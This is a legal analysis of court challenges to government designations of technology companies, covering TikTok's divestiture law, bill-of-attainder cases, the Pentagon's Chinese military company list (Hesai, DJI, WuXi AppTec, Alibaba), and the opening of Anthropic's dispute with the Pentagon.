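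The argument is weaker than it looks. The DSA requires the Commission to set the method for calculating fees by delegated act, but only allows it to do so for the user numbers that lead to designation. The Commission had not used that option by November 2026, and the court held in the Stripchat case that the Commission could still reject a company's figures if it gave adequate reasons. The AI Act also allows but does not require delegated acts on how to calculate compute. Lisle would have a better chance if the Commission cited the guidelines as though they were binding and did not explain why discarded data adds to a model's capabilities.

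Even then, a win might change little, because the court could annul the Commission's decision but leave it in force while the Commission wrote a better one. Lisle would have to carry out its duties in the meantime.

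## TikTok: a company named in an Act of Congress

In Europe, ByteDance could argue that TikTok was not the kind of service the law was aimed at, but it could not argue this in the United States because Congress named both ByteDance and TikTok in the statute. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, signed on 24 April 2024, also lets the president designate other companies under general criteria. ByteDance challenged the Act on four constitutional grounds and lost on all of them.

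### Two tracks in one Act

The Act covers apps controlled by a "foreign adversary", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It bars other companies from offering these apps in American app stores or hosting them on their servers, but does not bar the owners from running them. Violators face penalties of up to $5,000 for each user who gets the app as a result. The ban lifts after a "qualified divestiture", a sale that, in the president's judgment, ends the foreign control and leaves no working relationship with the old owner, including over the algorithm that recommends content.

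| | ByteDance and TikTok | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| How the Act applies | By name | The president designates the company |
| Conditions | None | Foreign adversary control, more than 1 million monthly users, and a significant threat to national security |
| Exempt apps | None | Apps mainly for product, business or travel reviews |
| Steps beforehand | None | Public notice, then a public report to Congress at least 30 days before the decision |
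| Start of the ban | 19 January 2025, 270 days after enactment | 270 days after the designation |
| Way out | Qualified divestiture | Qualified divestiture |

A company that the president designates could dispute the facts by arguing that it had only 900,000 monthly users, or that its Chinese shareholders owned less than the 20% stake that counts as control. It could also object that the president had skipped the report. The APA, though, would not help it against the president. TikTok could make none of these arguments because Congress named it in the Act.

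### Straight to an appeals court

The Act also gives the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges, so the parties had to present their evidence to an appeals court instead of the usual trial judge, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Companies had 165 days from enactment to challenge the Act itself. The judges worked from written declarations. Some of the government's evidence was classified, so TikTok could not answer it, but the judges relied only on the public record.

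In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit found that TikTok had standing although the ban applied to app stores and hosting companies, because the risk of penalties could make those companies drop TikTok even if the government never enforced the Act. But TikTok had no standing to challenge the general track. The court called that challenge premature because the president had not started the procedure against anyone. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not sue merely because a statute allowed an official to designate it one day.

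TikTok had more success in court in 2020, when President Trump tried to ban transactions with ByteDance under a law on economic emergencies. Two courts blocked the ban because it exceeded the powers that Congress had given him. Once Congress itself had acted, TikTok could no longer make that argument.

### Free speech and a law about one speaker

TikTok's strongest claim was under the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court treats choosing and arranging content as speech. The government replied that it was regulating Chinese control of the app, because China could collect data on Americans and secretly manipulate what they saw.

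The D.C. Circuit assumed that the law had to pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. TikTok argued that a security agreement it had negotiated with officials in 2021 and 2022 was a less drastic alternative. The agreement would have stored protected American data under outside supervision and let Oracle, an American software company, inspect the code. Officials had rejected it because some data would still reach China and they doubted that they could monitor compliance. The court accepted that a sale would work better than the agreement.

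The Supreme Court agreed to hear only the First Amendment question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. The Court ruled on 17 January 2025, two days before the ban began, and no justice dissented. Its opinion, *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), assumes without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and uses intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a law must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The justices relied only on the data collection justification and found that Congress would have passed the Act for that reason.

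The justices were cautious about letting Congress single out a company by name. A law that treats one speaker differently can be a disguised attack on the speaker's message, but strict scrutiny is unnecessary if some "special characteristic" of the speaker justifies the difference. The justices held that TikTok had such a characteristic because a foreign adversary could use its control of the platform to collect personal data from 170 million Americans. They stressed the "inherent narrowness" of this holding and said that a law targeting any other speaker would need its own inquiry. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, doubted that the law was neutral about content. He also rejected the government's argument about covert manipulation of content, since newspapers also make editorial choices that readers cannot see.

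If Congress named an AI developer in a similar law, it would need evidence about that developer and could not rely on TikTok's case alone, at least if the courts treated the law as a burden on speech. The courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects the output of AI models.

### Less process, or more?

TikTok also argued that the Act denied it equal protection. Other companies would get a public notice, a report and a presidential decision, while TikTok got none of these and could not use the exemption for review apps.

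The D.C. Circuit asked for more than a conceivable reason for treating TikTok differently, because the law burdened a single speaker, but found the difference justified. Congress had evidence of risks specific to TikTok and wanted to deal with them quickly, and it created the general track for threats that might appear later. The court added that TikTok had in some respects received more process than companies on the general track would, since it had negotiated with officials for a long time and Congress had considered its case individually.

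This argument has some merit, but negotiations are a poor substitute for a reasoned decision. A company that the president designates at least receives a public document explaining the security concern. Congress included no findings about TikTok in the Act, so the judges had to piece together Congress's reasons from committee reports, hearings and the government's declarations.

### What makes a law a bill of attainder

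The Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing bills of attainder. In England these were acts of Parliament that sentenced named people to death without a trial. American courts have extended the ban to lesser punishments, such as imprisonment, banishment, confiscation and exclusion from a profession. A challenger must show that a law punishes identifiable persons without a trial. The Supreme Court has struck down laws on this ground only five times, three of them just after the Civil War.

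*United States v. Lovett* (1946) concerned a law that cut off the salaries of three named federal employees whom Congress suspected of subversion. The Court held that this was punishment, because it barred them from government service without a trial. The ban on bills of attainder can also apply to a law that names no one, as in *United States v. Brown* (1965), which concerned a law that made it a crime for any member of the Communist Party to help run a trade union. The Court said that Congress could have written a general rule about dangerous conduct or characteristics and left courts to decide who met it, but had instead decided for itself that all party members were dangerous.

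*Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977) supplied the modern test of punishment. After President Nixon resigned, Congress ordered a federal agency to take custody of his papers and tapes. The Court asked three questions:

- whether the burden resembles those that history treats as legislative punishment
- whether the law, given the type and severity of the burden, reasonably furthers a purpose other than punishment
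- whether the legislative record shows an intention to punish

Nixon lost on all three. He was the only former president whose papers needed immediate attention, so he was "a legitimate class of one". Congress had also set up a commission to study how to preserve future presidents' papers. Similarly, the Act on foreign apps has a quick rule for the urgent case and a general procedure for later ones.

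### How named companies have fared

Companies have more difficulty than people in invoking the ban on bills of attainder. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban protects companies, though lower courts usually assume it does, and the punishments historically associated with such bills fit people better than businesses.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 named the Bell companies, the regional telephone businesses left after the break-up of AT&T, and restricted what they could do. It barred them from some kinds of electronic publishing for four years, and from certain long-distance services until they met conditions. BellSouth challenged both restrictions and lost both cases in the D.C. Circuit in 1998. The judges saw the restrictions as ordinary limits on lines of business, which were understandable because the Bell companies controlled the local networks.

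In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told most federal agencies to remove antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Moscow-based company, because Russia might use it to get into government computers. In December Congress wrote a broader ban into a defence statute. The ban had no expiry date, and the company had no way to escape it. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless held in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018) that the ban was not a punishment.

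The judges considered the second *Nixon* question the most important. They asked whether the burden was so out of proportion to the law's stated purpose that the purpose must be a cover for punishment. Kaspersky suggested milder measures, such as a time limit or a rule for every security company with Russian ties. The court replied that Congress may deal with the most urgent threat first. Because the ban left Kaspersky free to sell to everyone except the federal government, the court likened the government to a customer taking its business elsewhere. It also observed that being branded disloyal hurts people more than corporations, though it did not rule out that Congress could punish a company this way.

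Kaspersky also sued under the APA over the department's original order. The court dismissed the suit for lack of standing, because cancelling the order would have achieved nothing while the statute remained in force. Congress can therefore deprive a company of its APA claim against an agency's decision by writing that decision into law.

A similar ban names Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, and its competitor ZTE. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Huawei v. United States* (2019), federal agencies may not use the two companies' products or sign contracts with businesses that use them. Huawei argued that the ban was a bill of attainder and violated due process and the separation of powers. In February 2020, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Texas ruled for the government in *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. United States of America* (2020).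 *Judge rejects Huawei challenge to federal ban of its products* (Weber, 2020) reports that the judge cited a congressional commission's finding that Chinese technology companies are subject to direction by the Communist Party.

TikTok had more to lose than either company, since it faced exclusion from the whole American market. It compared the Act to confiscation and to a ban from a profession. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because ByteDance could sell the business and TikTok could return at any time. The court rejected a claim for compensation for similar reasons, since TikTok still had assets to sell, including its brand and user base. TikTok argued that a sale was impractical, but the court attributed much of the difficulty to China's export restrictions. The Supreme Court took only the free speech question, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling on attainder stands.

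At least one company has won a challenge to a law aimed at it. After an outage at a nuclear plant, New York passed a law in 2000 to stop the plant's owner, Consolidated Edison, from passing the cost on to customers. In *Consolidated Edison v. Pataki* (2002), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, struck the law down. The legislature had blamed the company for a past event and made it pay, whereas the laws on Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok were meant to prevent future harm.

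The line between prevention and punishment is less clear than these rulings suggest. In *Brown* the government also said it wanted to prevent harm, in that case political strikes, but the Supreme Court answered that punishment can be preventive. Courts have accepted this reasoning much more readily for people than for companies, though.

DeepSeek would therefore have little chance of overturning a ban on government use. *Kaspersky* is almost exactly on point, and DeepSeek, like most companies on the Entity List, may have no constitutional rights. A bill introduced in February 2025, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, would require federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's app, but it does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. The annual defence act signed in December 2025 does require the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, from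 its systems.

### What happened to the ban

Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025) recounts that TikTok went offline in the United States when the ban began and returned almost immediately. On 20 January 2025 President Trump, newly back in office, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act for 75 days, and he extended the pause several times. The Act allows only one extension, of at most 90 days, if the president certifies progress towards a sale. But courts rarely review a refusal to enforce a law, so the companies that carried TikTok relied on the president's promise not to enforce this one. In January 2026 ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture with Oracle and other investors, keeping a 19.9% stake, just below the 20% that counts as foreign control.

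### A class of one

A company that an official has singled out can also bring a "class-of-one" claim, an equal protection claim that does not depend on membership of any group. The claimant must show that the government intentionally treated it differently from others in a similar situation and had no rational basis for doing so. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed Grace Olech's claim against her Illinois village to proceed. Before connecting her house to the water supply, the village had demanded the right to use a 33-foot strip of her land, although it asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. She believed that officials resented an earlier lawsuit she had won.

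Tarn's claim over its June listing may fail even though its rival has an identical model and is not on the list, because lower courts usually require a comparator that is alike in every relevant respect. The department could point to Tarn's investors, security record or customers, and under rational-basis review almost any such difference is enough to justify treating the two companies differently.

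*Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008) would be another obstacle. The Court refused to let a dismissed state employee bring a class-of-one claim, reasoning that some decisions depend by nature on individual judgment. For example, a police officer who stops one speeding driver out of many does not violate that driver's rights by letting the others go. Some appeals courts have applied this reasoning to government contractors, and it would probably defeat Tarn's claim. A class-of-one claim against a threshold would be even harder to bring, since a threshold applies to everyone who exceeds it.

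### General criteria that fit only a few

Legislators can avoid naming a company by listing characteristics that hardly any other company has. The D.C. Circuit held such a law unconstitutional in *News America Publishing v. FCC* (1988). Congress had stopped the Federal Communications Commission from extending temporary waivers of a rule against owning a newspaper and a television station in the same market. The wording was general, but only Rupert Murdoch's company held such waivers, and the court said that the law struck him "with the precision of a laser beam." Because the law burdened a publisher, the court required more than minimal rationality, and it found that the difference in treatment had almost no connection with the law's supposed purpose.

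Planned Parenthood, the largest American provider of sexual and reproductive healthcare, was less successful. In July 2025 Congress withheld federal funds for a year under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, from certain organisations. The law applied to non-profit community providers that were mainly engaged in family planning, provided abortions, and had received more than $800,000 from Medicaid in fiscal year 2023. Of Planned Parenthood's 47 member organisations, 37 met these criteria, and only two other organisations in the country did.

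The law's history made its aim fairly plain. Earlier bills had named Planned Parenthood outright, and a 2017 bill had used a $350 million funding threshold that no other abortion provider would have met. Several legislators had said they wanted to defund the organisation. Indira Talwani, a trial judge in Massachusetts, blocked the law in July 2025 as a probable bill of attainder and a violation of equal protection.

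The First Circuit reversed this in December 2025, in *Planned Parenthood Federation of America, Inc. v. Kennedy*. It did not decide whether criteria that fit 39 organisations amount to naming them, because it found no punishment. Congress had set a condition for receiving public money, and the clinics could meet it by no longer providing abortions. The court accepted that the law matched its purpose imperfectly and that some legislators wanted to defund Planned Parenthood, but held that a call to defund the organisation was not a call to punish it.

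The judges applied rational-basis review to the equal protection claim. Planned Parenthood argued that the $800,000 threshold was a poor way to identify abortion providers. The court answered that Congress could start with the providers that received the most Medicaid money, since they might be the most likely to change their practices. It also read the law's coverage of "affiliates" as limited to organisations under common control, which avoided a possible conflict with freedom of association.

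The ruling is weaker authority than a final judgment because the court decided only that the claims were unlikely to succeed. The court also relied on Congress's wide discretion over spending, which would not help a state that regulated AI developers. Later that month, the First Circuit let the government enforce the law in 22 states that had won a separate order against it (Oliver 2025, *Appeals court sides with Trump on budget provision cutting Planned Parenthood funds*). Planned Parenthood dropped its own case at the end of January 2026 but kept the right to sue again (Shutt 2026).

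### Could a compute and revenue test fall in the same way?

California's thresholds for a large frontier developer, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue, also cover only a few companies. Suppose Tarn is one of them and challenges the law as a bill of attainder.

A bill of attainder claim by Tarn would probably fail at the first step, because duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents do not resemble the historical punishments. California's law also does not single anyone out in the legal sense. In *Communist Party v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1961), the Supreme Court said that a description can single people out as a name does if it rests on past conduct, because those people cannot escape it. Developers can enter or leave the coverage of California's law, since they can keep their next model below 10^26 FLOP and the revenue test starts afresh each January. The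 law is close to the general rule that *Brown* said a legislature may write. An equal protection claim would not help Tarn either unless the company could show that the law burdens speech, as the law in *News America* did.

A law could single out one company without naming it. Suppose a later law bars a developer from all state contracts if it trained a model above 10^26 FLOP before 2026 and had revenue between $500 million and $520 million in 2025. Only Tarn, with revenue of $510 million, meets both criteria, and it can't change that now. Developers that train larger models in 2027 are exempt, so the law does little for safety. Tarn would have a good argument that the criteria effectively name it and that the law's real purpose is to punish it.

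Even then, Tarn might lose. Courts have treated the loss of government business as a mild burden, and the state could try to show, as Congress did with Kaspersky, that Tarn posed the most urgent risk. Tarn's best evidence would be a legislative record in which legislators blamed it for something it had already done, as New York's legislators blamed Consolidated Edison. If legislators were instead angry about something Tarn had said, a First Amendment retaliation claim might serve it better. Planned Parenthood also made a retaliation claim, but Judge Talwani did not rule on it when she blocked the law. Anthropic has since made a similar claim against the Pentagon.

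## The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies: Hesai, DJI and Alibaba

A company that Congress names in a statute has few legal arguments left, as ByteDance and Kaspersky found. Companies on the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" have more, because Congress left that list open to APA review, unlike the Entity List. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List*, the Pentagon had successfully defended its listings up to its June 2026 update. In August, three companies won all or part of their cases within twelve days. The judges objected to how the Pentagon had reached or explained its decisions, but none found that any of the three companies was free of military ties.

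### Who is on the list

Congress first told the Pentagon to identify Chinese military companies in 1998, according to Chief Judge James Boasberg's opinion in *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for 2021 now requires the Secretary of Defense to publish a list of those that operate directly or indirectly in the United States every year until the end of 2030.

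A company qualifies for the list if the Chinese armed forces, security services or certain other state bodies own it, control it or use it as an agent. In December 2024 Congress extended the criteria to companies "affiliated with" those bodies, and the statute defines affiliation as a "close formal or informal association". A company can also qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor", a reference to China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. Being named a "Single Champion", a Chinese government title for leading manufacturers, can count towards this. Congress also required the Pentagon to publish a justification for each listing.

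The June 2026 list has 188 entries, compared with 20 under an earlier statute a few years ago (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to DoD blacklist*). WilmerHale counts 17 new parent companies and 48 new subsidiaries. The new parent companies include Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop large language models.

In the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the Pentagon justified listing Alibaba in two sentences. It said that Alibaba is indirectly affiliated with the commission that manages China's state-owned companies, and that it is a fusion contributor because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The entries for Baidu and the facial-recognition company SenseTime are identical to Alibaba's except for the company name. The Pentagon gave no reasons relating to any company's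 AI models, and it did not list DeepSeek or Zhipu.

A company cannot easily predict whether officials will consider its dealings with a ministry "close", especially in China, where any large technology company has to deal with the industry ministry. A company on the list may ask the Pentagon by email to reconsider, but the notice sets no deadline for an answer.

### What a listing costs

The list began as a way to name and shame companies, and Congress has since attached penalties to it. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend a procurement contract with a listed company. From 30 June 2027, it also may not buy other suppliers' goods or services that include a listed company's goods or services. WilmerHale notes an exception for products that merely contain a listed company's components. It is unclear whether this exception would cover an American contractor's software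 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models built into it.

The Department of Homeland Security may not contract with listed companies either, and the Department of Energy may not give them certain grants and loans. Another law stops the Pentagon from contracting with any business that hires a lobbyist who also works for a listed company. Listing a biotechnology firm can lead to a wider ban under the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal spending on "biotechnology companies of concern".

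### The list that disappeared

On 13 February 2026, the Federal Register posted an earlier version of the new list, which included Alibaba, Baidu and the electric car maker BYD. The Register took it down about an hour later. The only explanation was a note that the Pentagon had asked to withdraw the document, according to the Washington Examiner's *Government withdraws published annual list of companies with Chinese military ties* (2026).

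The withdrawn version also appeared to remove two memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC, but the June list kept both. CXMT sued in September. According to RadarOnline's *Pete Hegseth Hit With Lawsuit Over Pentagon's Stunning Chinese Military Blacklist U-Turn* (2026), the company says the Pentagon based its June decision largely on information it already had when it decided to remove CXMT. CXMT also suspects, but has not proved, that the White House intervened for political reasons.

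An agency's change of position is often a good basis for a challenge under the APA, because the agency must explain it. The Pentagon could reply that the February document was never its position because it was never officially published. The D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Humane Society v. Department of Agriculture* (2022), holding that the department could not simply withdraw a rule against the abuse of show horses once the Federal Register had made the text available for inspection. But that rule had gone through public comment, and the Pentagon's list does not go through it, so CXMT would have to persuade a court to extend the precedent.

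### Hesai: a chance to answer first

Hesai makes lidar, the laser sensors that self-driving cars use to measure distances. The Pentagon listed it in January 2024, and Hesai sued in May. That October the Pentagon cancelled the listing and immediately relisted Hesai, with additional reasons and evidence. A trial judge upheld the new listing in 2025, and Hesai appealed.

Hesai argued that the Pentagon had violated the Due Process Clause by giving it no warning and no chance to respond. The clause protects liberty and property, but damage to reputation alone does not trigger it. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had put a man's photograph on a flyer of "active shoplifters", and the Supreme Court held that the harm to his reputation did not give him a right to a hearing. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a police chief had posted notices in a town's liquor shops forbidding sales to a particular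 woman. The Court held that she was entitled to a hearing first, because she had lost the right to buy liquor there as well as her good name. Lawyers call this combination "stigma-plus".

The D.C. Circuit accepts two kinds of "plus". Either the government formally excludes the claimant from some category of government work, or the stigma is so severe that it largely shuts the claimant out of its trade. Hesai relied on its exclusion from contracts, and the court agreed on 18 August 2026. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) wrote that the label "Chinese military company" harmed Hesai's reputation, which the Pentagon did not dispute, and that the exclusions from contracts, grants and loans changed Hesai's legal status.

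The Pentagon objected that Hesai had not identified a single contract that it wanted but could not get. Garcia answered that being disqualified from consideration was itself the loss. He noted that in *Constantineau* the Supreme Court had not asked whether the woman barred from buying alcohol planned to buy any. But he left open what would happen if a company disclaimed all interest in government business.

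The court also did not discuss Hesai's nationality, although foreign nationality would be a serious obstacle for most companies on the Entity List. It said only that corporations are "persons" under the clause. The issue may not have come up because the Pentagon's list covers only companies that operate, at least indirectly, in the United States.

The court took the required procedure from its rulings on foreign terrorist organisations. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), it had held that once officials tentatively decide to designate an organisation, they must tell it, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, at least in writing. Officials can keep classified evidence secret, and they can postpone these steps only if they show a particular need to designate the organisation first.

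The Pentagon said that warning companies would let them hide their ties to Beijing, for example by moving assets into new entities. It cited a case in which the Supreme Court allowed officials to seize a yacht without notice because the owner could have sailed it away. Garcia found this unconvincing for Hesai, a publicly traded company that already knew of the Pentagon's interest because it had been on the list for months. The argument might be stronger for a small private company that the Pentagon had never listed, but officials would still have to explain the danger of warning that particular company.

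Finally, the Pentagon argued that its error was harmless because Hesai had not said what new evidence it would have offered. The trial judge accepted this argument, but the appeals court rejected it because it could not assume that a reply would have made no difference. Hesai never had a chance to answer the evidence that the Pentagon added in October.

Hesai won but stayed on the list. The court sent the case back so that the Pentagon could give Hesai the procedure it was owed, and left the 2024 listing in place in the meantime, as it had done with the terrorist organisations. The Pentagon had already listed Hesai again in June 2026. Garcia reasoned that the new listing arguably weakened the security case for keeping the old one, but also meant that cancelling the old one would achieve little. Hesai can make the same procedural argument against the June listing if the Pentagon again gave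 it no warning.

The right to respond could still be valuable. Suppose the department that listed Tarn, the imaginary developer with 40,000 chips, had relied on a report that a foreign state fund owned 15% of the company. If the listing both harmed Tarn's reputation and excluded it from contracts, Tarn would have the right under *Hesai* to see the report before being listed, unless it was classified, and to show that the fund sold its shares two years ago. Tarn would not have to show that it had lost a sale.

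A compute threshold would give Tarn no such right. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not require individual hearings for a general rule that affects many people alike. Colorado had raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40% without hearing the owners.

### DJI: the argument it left out

Four days before *Hesai*, the D.C. Circuit rejected a due process claim from DJI, the Chinese drone manufacturer. Garcia also wrote that opinion, and the other two judges on the panel were different. The facts were similar. The Pentagon had listed DJI in 2022, 2024 and 2025, each time without notice, and the listings carried the same exclusions from contracts.

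The court explains in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) that the difference was in DJI's brief, which argued only that the stigma had largely shut the company out of its trade. DJI's lawyers mentioned that it could not sell to the Pentagon, but did not argue that this exclusion was enough by itself, so the court treated the point as forfeited.

The argument that DJI did make requires severe losses. The court had accepted it for a dairy company that sold almost entirely to the government and effectively went out of business after officials decided that it lacked integrity. DJI had lost two large customers, and several states had banned their agencies from using its drones. But it still led the market, with about 90% of the world's consumer drone sales by one estimate that the court cited. A large AI developer with customers around the world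 would also have difficulty showing severe enough losses, so it would do better to rely on its exclusion from contracts.

DJI also argued that the Pentagon lacked evidence that DJI was receiving Chinese government assistance. The Pentagon had relied on a news article reporting that China's economic planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that brings subsidies and tax breaks. DJI said the article showed only that it could claim these benefits, not that it received them. The court held that the Pentagon could reasonably infer that DJI received them.

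The court also rejected DJI's complaint of unequal treatment. DJI had pointed out that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell were not on the list, though it said they had the same status and made products with military uses. The court said an agency must explain why it treats similar companies differently in its own decisions, but the Pentagon had never considered those three. It did not have to investigate every comparable company before listing one. By this reasoning, Tarn could not defeat its listing under the APA by pointing to a rival the department had never examined.

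DJI won on one point. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon had to find that DJI contributed to China's defence industry. The Pentagon's report had a section on this, but everything except the heading was blacked out. The trial judge upheld the finding based on other parts of the report and arguments from the government's lawyers. The appeals court held that this broke the rule, dating from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), that judges must assess an agency's decision only on the agency's own reasons.

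The case went back to the trial judge, who may read the secret section and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can have some form of access to it. If the secret reasons are sound, DJI could lose without ever learning them.

The court also had to decide whether the case was moot. A court must dismiss a case as moot if it can no longer give the claimant any effective relief. In June 2026, months after the hearing, the Pentagon had published a new list that gave new reasons for including DJI. The government had not argued that the case was moot, but judges must check anyway. They thought it was not moot because the January 2025 listing might still be harming DJI's reputation, and the Pentagon might list DJI again for the same reasons or with the same lack of notice. The court in *Hesai* adopted this reasoning.

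DJI sued in October 2024 and waited 22 months for the appeal ruling. The Pentagon publishes its list annually and issued two new ones in that time. If each new list ended the lawsuits over the last one, few challenges to a listing would reach an appeals court. But the judges limited their ruling to the evidence before them, so the Pentagon could still try to prove that the case is moot.

### WuXi AppTec and Xiaomi: getting the facts wrong

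WuXi AppTec does research and manufacturing for drug companies and gets about 70% of its revenue from American customers. The Pentagon justified listing it in one sentence, stating that China's state-assets commission indirectly owned WuXi and that WuXi was indirectly affiliated with the defence science agency and the army. WuXi saw the internal report behind this sentence only after it sued. The Pentagon argued that each of its three grounds was sufficient alone, so WuXi had to undermine all of them. On 7 August 2026, Boasberg found that the Pentagon had probably acted arbitrarily and granted a preliminary injunction.

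The Pentagon had claimed that an investment fund linked to a state-owned aircraft maker held 5.32% of WuXi, but WuXi's shares actually made up 5.32% of the fund's portfolio. WuXi calculated that a 5.32% stake would have been worth about $850 million, more than 40 times the fund's total assets, and that the fund's actual holding was worth about $200,000.

The other two grounds relied on a Chinese government table of approved drug studies, some at hospitals linked to the defence science agency or the army. The Pentagon said WuXi had obtained the approvals and run the studies in partnership with those institutions, but the table listed WuXi only as an outside laboratory. One of the applicants was the University of Michigan, and Boasberg remarked that the Pentagon's logic could make an American university a Chinese military company.

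He accepted that courts must be extremely deferential on national security, but held that an agency cannot misstate its own evidence. WuXi's case differs from DJI's, in which the company's lawyers disputed what the Pentagon could infer from an article it had read correctly.

WuXi also had to show irreparable harm. Customers had already cancelled projects, and a drug company that has spent months approving a new supplier is unlikely to switch back. WuXi could not recover its losses later because the government is generally immune from damages claims. Boasberg ordered the Pentagon not to give effect to the listing while the case continued, but left it free to list WuXi again for accurate reasons.

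He did not rule on WuXi's due process claim, but the case shows why the procedure in *Hesai* matters. WuXi met Pentagon officials in 2024 and 2025 to explain its business and ownership, but it could not have used those meetings to correct a mistake in a report written in May 2026. If the Pentagon had sent WuXi the report before publishing the list, WuXi could have pointed out the 5.32% error in a short letter.

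In November the Pentagon removed WuXi from the list to comply with the order but reserved the right to relist it on additional grounds, according to Global Times' *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*. The company may still face restrictions under the BIOSECURE Act. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIOSECURE Act Update*, the injunction does not bind the White House budget office, which can also designate biotechnology companies without relying on the Pentagon's list.

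The phone maker Xiaomi had won a similar case in 2021. The Pentagon had listed it under the 1998 statute, which at the time meant Americans would be barred from buying its shares. The Pentagon relied partly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found this evidence inadequate, partly because 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics, and granted an injunction in March. In May the Pentagon agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list. Contreras also granted an injunction to a mapping company in *Luokung Technology Corp. v. Dept. of Defense* (2021).

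Xiaomi would have a harder case today. Contreras read "affiliated with" in the old statute as requiring something close to common ownership or control. The current definition requires only a close association, which can be informal. The Pentagon can still lose if it misreads its evidence, as it did with WuXi.

### Alibaba: the lobbyists and the listing

Alibaba sued on 23 June 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. It challenges the listing under the APA and the Fifth Amendment, claiming that it received no fair procedure and that the designation is unconstitutionally vague. It says its board has no military ties and it makes products for retail, logistics and business computing.

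Alibaba also challenges the law on shared lobbyists, which took effect a week after Alibaba sued. The law lets Alibaba hire any lobbyist, but it made lobbying firms choose between Alibaba and clients with Pentagon contracts. All of Alibaba's more than two dozen registered lobbyists withdrew, O'Keeffe reports. Alibaba argued that it had lost its voice in Washington, in violation of the First Amendment. In July the Pentagon agreed not to apply the restriction to Alibaba while Judge Eumi Lee considered the question.

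On 26 October she granted a preliminary injunction. According to Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon*, she found that Alibaba was likely to succeed on this claim and had already lost opportunities to present its views to Congress and the executive branch. The order stops the Pentagon from refusing a contract to a company because that company shares a lobbyist with Alibaba. It does not protect contractors that share lobbyists with other listed companies, as Legal 500's *Alibaba Wins Injunction Against DOW's CMC Lobbying Ban* (2026) explains. Two BYD subsidiaries filed their own challenge to the lobbying restriction in September.

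Alibaba remains on the list despite the injunction, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. The Pentagon is still barred from signing procurement contracts with it. Lee wants to examine the administrative record, the evidence the Pentagon had when it made its decision, before she rules on whether the listing was lawful. The Pentagon gave notice in July that it had produced the record, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. Lee does not appear to have ruled on the listing by early December 2026.

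*Hesai* should help Alibaba, which faces the same label and the same exclusions from contracts, although the decision does not bind a court in California. Alibaba has a strong due process claim if the Pentagon gave it neither the evidence nor a chance to reply before June. The Pentagon might answer that Alibaba knew from the February version that a listing was likely. But Hesai also knew that the Pentagon was considering listing it, and the D.C. Circuit held that this was no substitute for seeing the evidence.

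If Alibaba wins on that claim, the result might only be a new decision by the Pentagon, with Alibaba still on the list in the meantime. To get the listing suspended, as WuXi did, Alibaba would probably have to show that the Pentagon was wrong about both the state-assets commission and the industry ministry, since either affiliation may be enough. That will depend on whether the record contains mistakes as plain as those about WuXi. If the record accurately describes Alibaba's dealings with the two bodies, the Pentagon will only have to persuade Lee that it could reasonably call those dealings close.

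## Anthropic and the Pentagon: one company, two statutes, opposite results

The Pentagon lists Chinese companies because of their ties to a foreign state. In March 2026 it excluded Anthropic, the American AI developer that makes the Claude models, because the company would not let the military use them for everything the law allows. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A trial judge in California rejected one designation on 27 August, and four weeks later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

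### From a contract term to a ban

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the background in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), mostly from undisputed facts. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

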